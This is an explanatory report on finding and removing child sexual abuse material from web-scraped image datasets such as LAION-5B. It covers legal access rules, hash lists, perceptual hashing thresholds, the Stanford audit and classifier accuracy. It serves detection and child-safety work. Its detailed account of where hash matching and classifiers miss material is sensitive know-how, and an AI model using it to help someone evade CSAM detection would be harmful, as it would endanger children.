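# Finding and removing illegal content in AI training data, and what removal does to the model

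## What illegal training data is, how it gets in and why it is removed

Models that generate images learn from very large collections of captioned pictures. Developers gather most of these automatically from the public web, too many for people to review, and some of the pictures are illegal to possess. The most serious kind is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a person under 18. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) confirmed that LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images, contained CSAM. Auditing such a dataset means finding, removing and reporting the illegal files, and estimating how many the search missed. It is harder to determine whether removal also leaves a model less able to produce new abuse images, because models can combine things they learned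 separately from legal pictures.

### From web page to training set

LAION, a German non-profit, built the LAION-5B dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a new snapshot of the web about every month, each covering some three billion pages. The process is unusually well documented. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how software searched the code of these pages for every image with alt-text, the short description a website supplies for people who cannot see the picture. The alt-text became the caption. Around 300 small rented machines then downloaded the images. The software removed very short captions and very small files, and scored the remaining pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text matches a picture. Filtering by CLIP score cut 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion.

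The crawl collects an illegal image if it is on a public page that the crawler reaches. The CLIP filter doesn't remove the image if its caption is accurate, because the filter scores only how well the caption fits. As a safety measure, LAION also used CLIP to filter out content it took to be illegal, and ran a classifier (a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category) for pornographic and sexualised images. It tagged the images that this classifier picked out, about 3% of the total, but left them in the dataset so that users could decide what to do with them. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that these checks were likely to miss harmful images and to flag harmless ones by mistake. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel called this a missed opportunity, because LAION had relied on its own filter when a child-safety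 organisation could have helped it to screen out known abuse images.

LAION then published a link dataset, a table of web addresses, captions and scores that doesn't contain the images themselves. Its predecessor, *LAION-400M* (2021), had the same form and came with a tool for downloading the images in bulk. Anyone training a model runs such a tool to get their own copy of every image still online. Illegal files are therefore downloaded at two points, first when the builder collects images to filter them, and again when each user downloads the images on the finished list. The users' copies differ depending on when they were made. About 30% of the addresses that Thiel's team checked in 2023 were already dead, so people who downloaded earlier may hold files that nobody can now inspect from the list alone.

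The developer of a model also chooses which part of the dataset to train on. According to Thiel, the first models trained on LAION-5B used a broad cross-section of it, including images with a high score for explicit content. Most of the CSAM he found was among those images.

The team behind DataComp, a later dataset from the same kind of source, was stricter and discarded whatever its classifiers flagged as explicit, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). But the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents collecting data first and filtering it afterwards as the typical method, and lists unsafe content among the noise to expect.

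### What is unlawful to hold

US federal statutes still use the term "child pornography", which they define as a visual depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. American courts have begun to write "CSAM" instead because it describes the content more accurately, as Judge John Lee explains in a footnote to *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

That case concerns AI-generated CSAM, meaning CSAM made or altered with a generative model. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the US constitution protects the possession of such images at home if they show no real person and never leave the house. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts this with Britain, where making, possessing or distributing the images is a crime whether or not a real child appears in them. The American exception is probably of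 little use to anyone holding a scraped dataset, because a file that a crawler found on the public web has already been shared outside the home. Generated images are also now so realistic that a holder could seldom be sure that no real child was involved.

Scraped data can break other laws too. It contains intimate pictures published without the consent of the person shown. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION-5B had a lot of these, that their legality varies by jurisdiction, and that a viewer often cannot tell whether the person is an adult. Text can also be illegal. In Britain it is an offence to possess written guidance on abusing children or, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Photographs of identifiable people are personal data, and when LAION withdrew its dataset in December 2023, its statement cited the article on erasure in European data-protection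 law.

Nearly all the evidence on illegal training data nevertheless concerns CSAM. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, attribute CSAM's special status to the law. They write that no other kind of media is illegal to create, possess or distribute in the United States, and they think this is broadly true elsewhere. That seems too strong for Britain, which also has offences for extreme pornography. Perhaps more important in practice, the near-total ban on CSAM has led many countries to authorise hotlines that receive and assess reports of it, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK. Hotlines and police forces keep lists of the files they have assessed, and an auditor can check a dataset against these lists.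 Intimate images of adults are harder to identify as illegal because their legality depends on consent, which the image does not show.

### Who may look

The same laws that give people a reason to find these files also restrict how they can search for them. Kale and colleagues describe the legal position of four groups, mainly under US law. In their table, a hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets a computer recognise a known image without anyone viewing it.

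| | General public | AI developers and providers | Hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Obtain hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

In the limited cases, a company that detects CSAM on its own platform may sometimes extract embeddings from it (lists of numbers that represent an image's content) and train a detector on them. For more direct uses, the company needs a partnership with the police or a hotline, which can grant secure access for a defined purpose. Hotlines may hold the material but may not test whether a generative model can produce it. Only the police may do everything in the table, but Kale and colleagues point out that the police may lack the money or technical expertise.

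The table has no column for independent auditors, who are typically academics. By default they count as members of the general public and may not even obtain hashes. In practice, they work by arrangement with other organizations. Thiel's team sent web addresses to a Microsoft service that fetched each image and compared it with known material, so the images never reached the team's machines. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a hotline, reviewed the matches and reported which were CSAM, which were something else and which were too ambiguous to classify. NCMEC supplied a set of hashes.

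This division of labour is workable, but it limits how well auditors can check their results. Someone who builds a detector for tumours or spam checks it by looking at what it flagged and at some of what it let through. An auditor of CSAM depends on a hotline to check the flagged material and usually cannot check what was let through. Other researchers cannot repeat the work on a shared test set, because no public one can lawfully exist. Viewing the material can also harm the people who are allowed to do so, and Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the known effects.

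Britain is trying to loosen one of these restrictions. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson, a Home Office minister, conceded that companies were legally blocked from testing whether their models could produce CSAM, or ran a significant legal risk if they tried. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 therefore lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise to carry out such tests. The defence depends on further regulations, which Parliament must approve, as the minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Only some of the Act was in force by July 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. The government has presented the defence as a way to test models, and it is unclear whether it would help someone searching a dataset.

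### Three reasons to remove a file

People who call for removing CSAM from training data may have any of three goals: to ensure that the holder of the data possesses nothing illegal, to stop images of real victims from circulating, or to make models less able to produce abuse images. They often conflate these goals, although each needs its own test of success.

A particular copy of a dataset is lawful to possess if no illegal file is left on the disks. The legal risk of holding a copy that still contains illegal files is unclear. Thiel told Hendrix that the relevant laws are usually aimed at something more intentional than a thousand illegal images that a research group never knew it had among almost six billion. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, still advised everyone working on generative AI to check their servers at once, both for the affected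 datasets and for models derived from them. He doubted, however, that US law covered the models, because a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are probably not a "visual depiction" of anything. Britain has since legislated against models, but only those that someone has optimised to produce CSAM. According to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the maximum sentence for possessing, adapting or supplying such a model is five years, and the offence will not criminalise AI developers. So a developer who trains a general model and later deletes the illegal files from the training data may well have put its legal position in order, even though the deletion does not change the model.

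Every copy of an image further exposes the child in it, so victims need the website's host to take the picture down, other holders to delete their copies, and models not to reproduce it. If LAION only deletes a row from its table, the picture stays at its web address and on the disks of everyone who has already downloaded it. Image models can also memorise individual training pictures and generate something very close to them, which is why Gupta thought that a model trained on CSAM could amount to a store of it. Plaintiffs suing xAI allege that its chatbot Grok learned from CSAM and recreated the abuse of actual victims, as reported in Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), though no court has yet established that it did. Checking a model for memorised images is difficult even for a willing developer, because current techniques involve prompting the model for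 the image, which is itself illegal in the United States.

What the model can generate is a separate concern, and it has become more urgent. The IWF found more AI-generated CSAM images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Counting illegal files in a dataset can't show what a model can generate, so researchers have to test the model itself, measuring how often it produces the unwanted content and how much effort a determined user needs to get it. Because they are not allowed to generate CSAM, they mostly study harmless combinations instead. A model trained on a dataset with no CSAM could still generate it through composition, which means combining things it saw separately in training into something it never saw. A dataset with a few illegal files left in it is still unlawful to hold, but those files might add almost nothing to what the model can generate. Kale and colleagues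 consider it an open question whether removing, say, 99.9% of the CSAM would stop a model from learning to depict it. Offenders also take models whose weights are public and train them further on their own CSAM, which cleaning the original dataset can't prevent.

### Recall, false positives and precision

At least for the first two aims, much depends on how well an auditor's tools detect what the auditor is looking for. Three measures describe this. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 photographs, of which 100 show a heron. A program searching for herons flags 90 of those 100 and mistakenly flags 999 other photographs.

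Recall is the share of target items that the program finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

The program has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, but eleven out of twelve of its flags are wrong because herons are so rare that even a small fraction of everything else outnumbers them. If the archive had only 10 herons, the same program's precision would drop below 1%. CSAM is far rarer than that in a web-scale dataset. A program with a false positive rate of one in a thousand would flag nearly six million innocent pairs in LAION-5B. A developer might delete them all and accept the loss, but an auditor who wants to know what they are would have to ask a hotline's staff to look.

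Precision can be measured, because a hotline can check the flagged items. Recall matters most for possession and for victims, but it depends on the files that nobody flagged. The owner of the bird archive could estimate recall by counting the herons in a few thousand unflagged photographs. An auditor of LAION-5B isn't allowed to look at the images, and a random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly contain no CSAM anyway.

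## Matching files against lists of known illegal material

An audit usually starts with known material, the files already on a hotline's or police force's list. The auditor only has to compare the hashes on the list with hashes of the files in the dataset.

### How an image gets onto a list

At the IWF, a human assessor views every suspected image, grades its severity and adds descriptive tags. A separate team checks the assessments. Once an assessor classes an image as criminal, software computes its hashes, which the IWF offers in PhotoDNA, MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 formats. The charity also exchanges data with the British police database of abuse images. Police records of identified victims can show whether an older teenager in a picture was under 18, which is often impossible to judge by eye. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, the list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025,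 including 317,101 added that year.

*Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) compares five operators of hash databases, which differ in how they review files and what they accept. Two require three reviewers to agree on every file. One varies the number of reviewers with the difficulty of the case, another went from three to two because the third added little, and one leaves the procedure to its member organisations. The smallest database has fewer than 500,000 entries because it accepts only material showing severe abuse of real children under 13. The largest has more than 10 million and includes a category for material that is harmful to children but isn't classed as CSAM, so a match with a list doesn't always mean that the file is illegal.

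Rottier and her colleagues also had Dutch police experts classify 2,031 images and videos. The experts agreed on 89% of files when they could not see earlier votes and on 97% when they could. Even then, the three votes on a file differed about 8% of the time, usually because of the age of the person shown or because only one reviewer recognised a harmless-looking picture as part of a known abuse series. Unsure reviewers tended to choose "Other", which keeps the file off the list.

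Files on a list are very rarely there by mistake. Concentrix (2024), a content-moderation company, reviewed 538,922 images and videos on NCMEC's list twice each and found 59 that did not belong there, which NCMEC removed. Agreement was much higher than the Dutch police achieved, but the doubtful cases had presumably been excluded before the audit began. The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already classed every file as illegal, and the Dutch experiment suggests that knowing an earlier verdict raises agreement. Concentrix could not count the illegal files that NCMEC had seen but left off the list.

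### Exact copies

MD5 and the SHA family are cryptographic hashes, which turn a file of any size into a code of fixed length (128 bits for MD5). Identical files always get the same code, while changing one bit of a file gives it a completely different one. A developer's program computes the code of each file as it arrives and looks that code up in the hotline's list. Sixteen million MD5 codes fit into about a quarter of a gigabyte of memory and a lookup is almost instant, so nearly all of the time is spent downloading and reading the files.

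LAION (2024) cleaned LAION-5B without opening any of the dataset's image links. It had already computed hashes of the images in early 2023 so that users could detect whether someone had since replaced the picture at an address. A year later, the IWF and the Canadian Centre gave it lists containing 16.2 million hashes in total. LAION compared these lists with its stored hashes and deleted the matching rows.

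Accidental false matches are too unlikely to matter with this method. If six billion files and sixteen million listed files all had random 128-bit hashes, the chance of even one accidental match would be less than one in a billion billion. The typical error is a miss, because websites routinely resize and recompress uploaded pictures, and every re-encoded version is a new file with a new hash. One photograph can exist online as dozens of different files, of which a hotline may have received two or three. The developer's own software can also cause misses if it shrinks images before computing their hashes.

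The choice of list makes a large difference. In LAION-5B, the Canadian Centre's 14 million hashes matched 1,129 entries, while the IWF's 2.2 million matched 18. A developer with access only to the IWF list would therefore have removed very little.

### Near-copies and the match threshold

Perceptual hashes are designed to recognise a picture after such routine processing. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example. A program turns the picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest, and the resulting 25 digits are the hash. Saving the picture in another format hardly affects which squares are bright, so most of the digits stay the same.

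The functions used to detect CSAM are more elaborate. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, measures the edges in each part of a picture and produces 144 numbers. PDQ, which Meta made public in 2019, breaks a picture down into waves of light and dark and produces 256 bits.

To compare two binary codes, a program counts the positions at which they differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. It reports a match if the distance is no greater than a threshold that the user has chosen. PhotoDNA needs a different measure of distance, but its threshold works in the same way. Suppose that a list contains one picture of a heron, with the 12-bit code 1100 1010 0110, and that a dataset contains these four pictures:

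| Picture in the dataset | Code | Distance from the listed code |
|---|---|---|
| Good copy of the heron | 1100 1010 0111 | 1 |
| Garden statue in the same position | 1110 1010 0100 | 2 |
| Poor copy of the heron | 1101 1000 0111 | 3 |
| Street scene | 0101 0110 1010 | 6 |

A threshold of 0 misses both copies, and a threshold of 1 finds only the good one. A threshold of 2 adds a false match, the statue, and still misses the poor copy. A threshold of 3 finds both copies and the statue. No threshold finds both copies without the statue, because the statue's code is closer to the listed code than the poor copy's is.

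False matches also increase quickly as the threshold rises. Of the 4,096 possible 12-bit codes, one is at distance 0 from the heron's, 13 are within distance 1, 79 within 2 and 299 within 3. If unrelated pictures had random codes, each would have a 0.02% chance of matching the heron at a threshold of 0 and a 7% chance at a threshold of 3. Longer codes reduce the problem because a far smaller share of all possible codes is within a few bits of a listed one.

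Real pictures don't have random codes, so unrelated pictures can match. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, made about 50 million comparisons among a million photographs from Flickr. With most functions, unrelated pictures differed in about half their bits on average, as random codes would, and PDQ's distances were tightly clustered around that value. But one function gave 5,527 pictures the same code. In *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, a 64-bit hash grouped a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug together because each was a small object on a plain background. PDQ also produces a quality score, which is low for pictures with too little detail to hash reliably.

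### Claims and tests of accuracy

The most favourable figures for PhotoDNA come from private tests. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) cites one with a false positive rate of about 1 in 50 billion and recall above 99% when nobody was trying to evade it. NCMEC has claimed fewer than one false positive in a trillion, with under 2% of copies missed. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, doubts the NCMEC figure and suspects it mixes measurements with mathematical assumptions.

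It is also unclear whether these rates are per file or per comparison. If "1 in 50 billion" is the rate for each file checked against a whole list, the 5.85 billion images of LAION-5B would probably produce no false matches. If it is the rate for each comparison of one file with one listed hash, checking LAION-5B against the three million image hashes on the IWF's list would involve some 18 million billion comparisons and produce about 360,000 false matches.

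Independent tests of PhotoDNA are scarce because Microsoft controls access to it. McKeown and Buchanan had to leave it out of their study. Steinebach, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, was able to test it and reports that he knows of no official threshold for a match. He compressed 2,000 similar-looking photographs and measured how many PhotoDNA still recognised. As he loosened the threshold in equal steps, the share recognised rose from 5% to 48%, 76% and 91%. A claim of 99% recall therefore means little without the threshold used and the false positive rate at that threshold.

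*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel presented at a security conference in 2026, is the most critical assessment. It concludes that PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash produce too many false positives and false negatives for large-scale scanning. The study deliberately searched for collisions, though, so it doesn't give the error rate to expect in an ordinary collection of web images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection told academic critics in 2023 that platforms had scanned with PhotoDNA for years without the large number of false positives that opponents had predicted. This is plausible if platforms set strict thresholds, but strict thresholds probably also make them miss more copies, and platforms don't see those misses in day-to-day operation.

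PDQ is easier to study because anyone can run it. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) estimated how many false matches PDQ would produce if 4.5 billion images, roughly a day's traffic on WhatsApp, were checked against a list of 100,000. The estimate was about 1 million at the strictest of three thresholds, 130 million at the middle one and 1.6 billion at the loosest.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (October 2026) reports a benchmark in which PDQ recognised about half of a set of deliberately altered copies when its threshold allowed one false match in ten million pairs. At that rate, comparing LAION-5B with the IWF's list would produce nearly two billion false matches. A usable threshold would have to be much stricter and would find fewer copies. However, most copies on the web have only been through routine processing, so PDQ should recognise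 a larger share of them than it did in the benchmark. For two 64-bit codes, the benchmark found no usable threshold when it allowed only one false match in 100 million pairs.

Developers in other fields can tune the threshold on their own data. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that extracts pictures from digitised books, chose the threshold that worked best on its own hand-labelled duplicates. A dataset auditor can't label CSAM, so has to rely on tests with ordinary pictures or on advice from the hotline.

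### Cost at billions of files

Matching perceptual hashes takes more computing than matching cryptographic ones, because the codes of matching images can differ slightly and a simple lookup finds only identical codes. Comparing every image in LAION-5B with every image hash on the IWF's list would take about seven months at a billion comparisons a second. *Institutional Books* describes a standard shortcut: cut each code into bands and compare only codes that have a band in common. In the heron example, two codes that differ in at most two places must be identical in at least one of their three bands of four digits. A program can find identical bands with a simple lookup, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of files. If it compared every pair in a collection, the work would grow with the square of that number.

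Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle for a well-funded developer. Thorn's *2026 mid year update advancing child safety* (2026) reports that about 1.1 trillion files have been processed to detect CSAM and that 86 companies use Thorn's detection products. For a dataset of links, obtaining the images is the larger expense, because a perceptual hash can only be computed from the image itself.

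### Lists of web addresses

Comparing web addresses requires no images. The IWF keeps a list of addresses where it has confirmed CSAM, mainly so that internet companies can block them. According to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, 260,699 addresses were on the list at some point in 2025, but only 6,923 (less than 3%) were on it on an average day, because staff check the list daily and remove any address where the material is gone. This makes the list suitable for blocking but not for auditing a dataset, which contains addresses that a crawler collected years ago and that the list may no longer include.

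An address list also misses copies of a listed image at other addresses, and a listed address may have shown something harmless on the day the crawler visited. When LAION checked its dataset against address hashes from the IWF, it found a single match. Address lists are probably more useful before collection starts. Kale and colleagues describe developers using lists of allowed and disallowed websites to keep their crawlers away from sites that host CSAM.

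### Who gets the lists

Hotlines don't publish their hashes. Ofcom notes that researchers have reconstructed rough likenesses of the original pictures from perceptual hashes, and *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) raises the possibility that a PhotoDNA hash is legally CSAM in coded form. Secrecy also makes it harder for offenders to evade detection.

Organisations therefore get access by contract. The IWF licenses its list to its members. More than 200 members used its services in 2025, and 54 of them subscribed to the list. Its PhotoDNA hashes have also been available through NCMEC's platform since 2019, according to the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*. Microsoft and Google offer their detection tools free to organisations that qualify. Ofcom says a company may still go without a list because of the cost, the conditions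 of entry, or the reluctance of some list owners to be associated with it.

These arrangements were designed for online platforms, which check what their users upload. A large company such as Amazon, which scans its training data against hashes of known CSAM, can use the same channels to check both uploads and training data. A university group or volunteer project that assembles a dataset has no users and often no legal department, and it may be unclear whether it counts as an AI developer or a member of the public. LAION, which had relied on its own filters, received hash lists in February and March 2024, after it withdrew LAION-5B. It has since called for a joint initiative to give researchers who build datasets access to such lists.

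Small teams can also have a hotline or a technology company do the matching for them, as Thiel's team did. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends that builders of future datasets use a tool such as PhotoDNA or work with a child-safety organisation.

A list is only useful if it contains the right type of hash. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*, which is about video, explains that one type of hash cannot be converted into another. The same is true of images, because a hash contains too little of the picture to compute a different hash from it. LAION had stored only cryptographic hashes, so it could not have used a PhotoDNA list without downloading billions of images again. Hotlines keep the originals and can compute new hashes from them. The IWF lets safety-technology companies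 do this with their own hash functions inside a secure environment.

### What no list contains

Hash matching can find only material that someone has already assessed, even with a perfect hash function and access to every list. The Tech Coalition, an industry body, acknowledges in *Understanding CSAM detection* that hash matching does not identify new material. That includes newly generated images and decades-old photographs that nobody has reported. A perceptual hash also does not identify the person or place in an image. Ofcom points out that two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match. Likewise, a second photograph of the same abuse from another angle needs its own entry on the list.

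The result of a check also goes out of date. About a tenth of the hashes on the IWF's list at the end of 2025 had been added that year, so a dataset that passed a check in December 2024 might fail the same check a year later, even if none of its files had changed. A developer that has kept the hashes of its files can repeat the comparison with little computation whenever the list grows, but the comparison will still miss any illegal image that never reaches a hotline.

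## Searching for illegal material that no list contains

Finding illegal images that no hotline has assessed requires software that classifies images by their content and a person who may lawfully view the ones it selects. The best-documented attempt to do this for a training dataset is the audit of LAION-5B that David Thiel led at the Stanford Internet Observatory in autumn 2023. His team used hash matching to find a first set of illegal images, then searched for images similar to them.

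### How the Stanford audit began

In August 2022, someone told Hugging Face, which hosted LAION-5B, that an entry in the dataset seemed to relate to paedophilia. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead, but that they had removed the entry anyway because of its caption. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, thought this was far too slow. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), he tipped off Thiel about an entry whose Spanish caption appeared to describe child exploitation.

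Thiel's team ran the sample it had received through PhotoDNA and got no matches. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none. Neither result proved much, because a caption can be wrong about its picture, and an image that PhotoDNA doesn't recognise may be harmless or may be new to the hotlines. LAION's lead engineer had written in a public chat in 2021 that there was no guarantee its filters had caught everything. But the people discussing the dataset couldn't lawfully open suspicious links, so the evidence remained anecdotal. In September 2023 Thiel's team began to design a search that a hotline could check.

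### From billions of entries to a checkable sample

The PhotoDNA service accepted about five web addresses a second. At that rate, checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years, and checking even the 3% of images that LAION had tagged as sexual would have taken more than a year. Thiel therefore started with the entries most likely to be illegal. He chose them mainly by the explicit-content score that LAION's classifier had given each image, and partly by their captions.

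This made the audit feasible, but the score measures how sexual an image looks, not the age of the person in it, and a picture of abuse with little visible nudity may rank low. Searching captions is no more dependable. It finds only wording the searcher knows, in languages the searcher has thought of, and the dataset's English translations probably lose slang and coded phrases. Most of the CSAM that Thiel described to Hendrix had high scores, but he looked at high-scoring images first, so this is weak evidence that low-scoring images are clean.

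PhotoDNA then compared the selected images with lists of known material. This stage missed every image whose link no longer worked and every image that was not already on the lists. The team sent the addresses of the matching images to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection for review.

The Canadian Centre couldn't always judge the age of the person shown, a common problem because scraped data contains many intimate photographs. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensics researcher at Purdue University who has police status for her work, told 404 Media that she won't scrape even adults-only forums because she can't verify anyone's age. If a hotline confirms only the clear cases, its count will tend to leave out older teenagers whom nobody has identified.

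### Searching by resemblance

The team used confirmed images to find others. LAION had computed a CLIP embedding for each image, and images with similar content have similar embeddings. A nearest-neighbour search takes the embedding of one image and finds the closest embeddings in the dataset.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a photograph of a heron has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). To compare it with another picture's embedding, a program multiplies the two first numbers, multiplies the two second numbers and adds the products. The embeddings are all scaled to length 1, so identical ones score 1 and different ones score less.

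| Other picture | Embedding | Similarity to the heron photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The same heron from another side | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| A stork | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.77 + 0.17 = 0.94 |
| A car park | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |

A perceptual hash would probably not match the two heron photographs, but their embeddings are close together, so the search can lead from a listed image to an unlisted one of the same scene. According to 404 Media, related images of victims did cluster this way. But the stork scores almost as high as the second heron, because embeddings capture the theme of a picture better than exactly who or what is in it. The neighbours of an abuse image can therefore include legal pornography, so resemblance alone doesn't show that a picture is illegal.

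The search also goes wrong if it starts from a false match. If PhotoDNA had wrongly matched a photograph of a toaster, to use Thiel's example, the search would have returned more toasters. The team therefore wanted the Canadian Centre to weed out false matches before the search for neighbours began.

The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which the team again checked with PhotoDNA. The first selection had ranked some of these too low to include. But the method finds only images that resemble those already confirmed, so it could easily miss a kind of abuse image that was absent from the starting set.

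Until this point, the audit could find new places to look but could confirm only known material. The team next took candidates that PhotoDNA had not matched and ran them through a classifier from Thorn, which estimates whether an image is CSAM even if nobody has seen it before. It ran the classifier in a temporary cloud environment and sent the addresses of the highest-scoring images to the Canadian Centre. This stage could find CSAM absent from every list, but only among images that were still online and that an earlier stage had selected.

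Finally, the team compared NCMEC's cryptographic hashes with those stored in the dataset's metadata. Thiel called this "not the most desirable way to do it", since even a slight change to a file prevents a match. But unlike the other checks, it didn't need a live link, so a match could show that a dead address had once led to a known abuse image.

### What the two counts mean

The audit's combined methods identified 3,226 entries as likely CSAM. Outside organisations with the authority to view the material, or to check it on the team's behalf, confirmed 1,008 of them.

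It would be a mistake to read the remaining 2,218 as false alarms. The Stanford Internet Observatory explains that the Canadian Centre confirmed matches "where possible". A link can die before anyone reviews it, and a reviewer may be unable to judge a person's age. An unreviewed match with a hotline's list is also much stronger evidence than an unreviewed score from a classifier, though the total of 3,226 doesn't distinguish between them. (The 404 Media article says in another passage that third parties confirmed at least 2,000 entries, which conflicts with its own figure of 1,008.)

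Both figures count entries in the dataset. The number of distinct images is smaller, because Thiel found duplicates, and the number of children may be smaller still. About one in 1.8 million entries in the dataset is suspected CSAM. Neither figure is an estimate of all the CSAM in LAION-5B, and Thiel considered his total a significant undercount.

### Why LAION's filters missed it

LAION had also used CLIP to look for illegal images, but by comparing each picture with a list of unwanted terms and discarding those that seemed to match. Thiel told Hendrix that only some of the terms were sensible. CLIP learned to connect words with images from captions on the web, and people who post abuse images rarely use legal terms in their captions, so a legal term for a child's age does little to help CLIP find those images. Thiel had no doubt that the filter removed some illegal images.

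Thiel argued that with a child-safety organisation's help, LAION could have removed effectively all known CSAM while it was assembling the dataset. He is probably right that this was the best time. LAION's machines were downloading the images anyway, so they could have computed perceptual hashes before any more links died. His claim that LAION could have removed effectively all of it is optimistic, because hotlines' lists differ greatly and perceptual hashing misses some altered copies. The sexual-content score, which LAION had calculated for a different purpose, was more useful to Thiel than the filter intended for illegal material.

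LAION replied on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published, and told 404 Media the same day that it was withdrawing the dataset. In its statement, LAION referred to "reports in the press" about the research, defended its filters as rigorous, and said that it was already working with the IWF to find and remove illegal content. It also invited the Stanford researchers to help improve the filters. The wording suggests that LAION learned of the findings from journalists, and 404 Media had the study before publication, but LAION did not explicitly complain about this in the statement. If Thiel's team did not go to LAION first, one possible reason is that, by his account, the person who brought him the original sample had already tried and failed to get somebody to act. A private warning, however, would have let LAION withdraw the dataset before the public knew that it contained links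 to CSAM.

### How developers build a classifier without holding the images

Few organisations can build a tool like Thorn's. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, and that products from Thorn and Google account for most of the disclosed use. It describes two ways to build such a classifier.

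The more direct method is to train a detection model on confirmed CSAM, which a partner hotline or the police supplies under controlled access. The developer adds harmless images and legal pornography so that the model learns to tell the three apart. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), for example, used images that experts at Poland's national hotline, Dyżurnet, had collected and labelled.

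Embeddings can reduce how much illegal material a developer or its customers need to store. According to Hive's documentation, *CSAM Detection*, the classifier that the company offers with Thorn converts each submitted file into an embedding, permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding. Someone still has to process the original lawfully once, and the classifier can't use any detail that the embedding leaves out.

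The other way is to train only on legal data. A developer trains one model to detect nudity and another to estimate age, then flags pictures in which a person appears to be both naked and under 18. François and colleagues point out that this misses abuse images in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. The two models' errors also accumulate. If the nudity detector recognised 90% of relevant images and the age estimator 80%, and their errors were independent, together they would find only 72%.

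A classifier can also work without examining the image. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) describes one that reads only file paths (the names of files and the folders that contain them) and achieved precision and recall above 90%. This is useful to an investigator with a suspect's hard drive. It would probably work less well on a scraped dataset, where most addresses and captions come from ordinary websites and illegal files are far rarer.

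### Published accuracy

According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no company had published a model card for a CSAM classifier before November 2026. A model card explains how a model was trained, how well it performs and where it fails. OpenAI (2026) published one on 16 November for a new image classifier, which it had trained and tested with NCMEC on restricted data from past cases.

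*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, an auditor who relied on the classifier would miss almost four in ten abuse images of Black children, but only one or two in ten of the others. The overall recall figure would not show this difference.

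Other classifiers may well have the same fault. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* describes a University of Bristol evaluation that found CSAM detection tools often perform worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds. Rodriguez and colleagues add that American racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance, so the figures show a problem without identifying its cause. OpenAI's classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and ROOST notes that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

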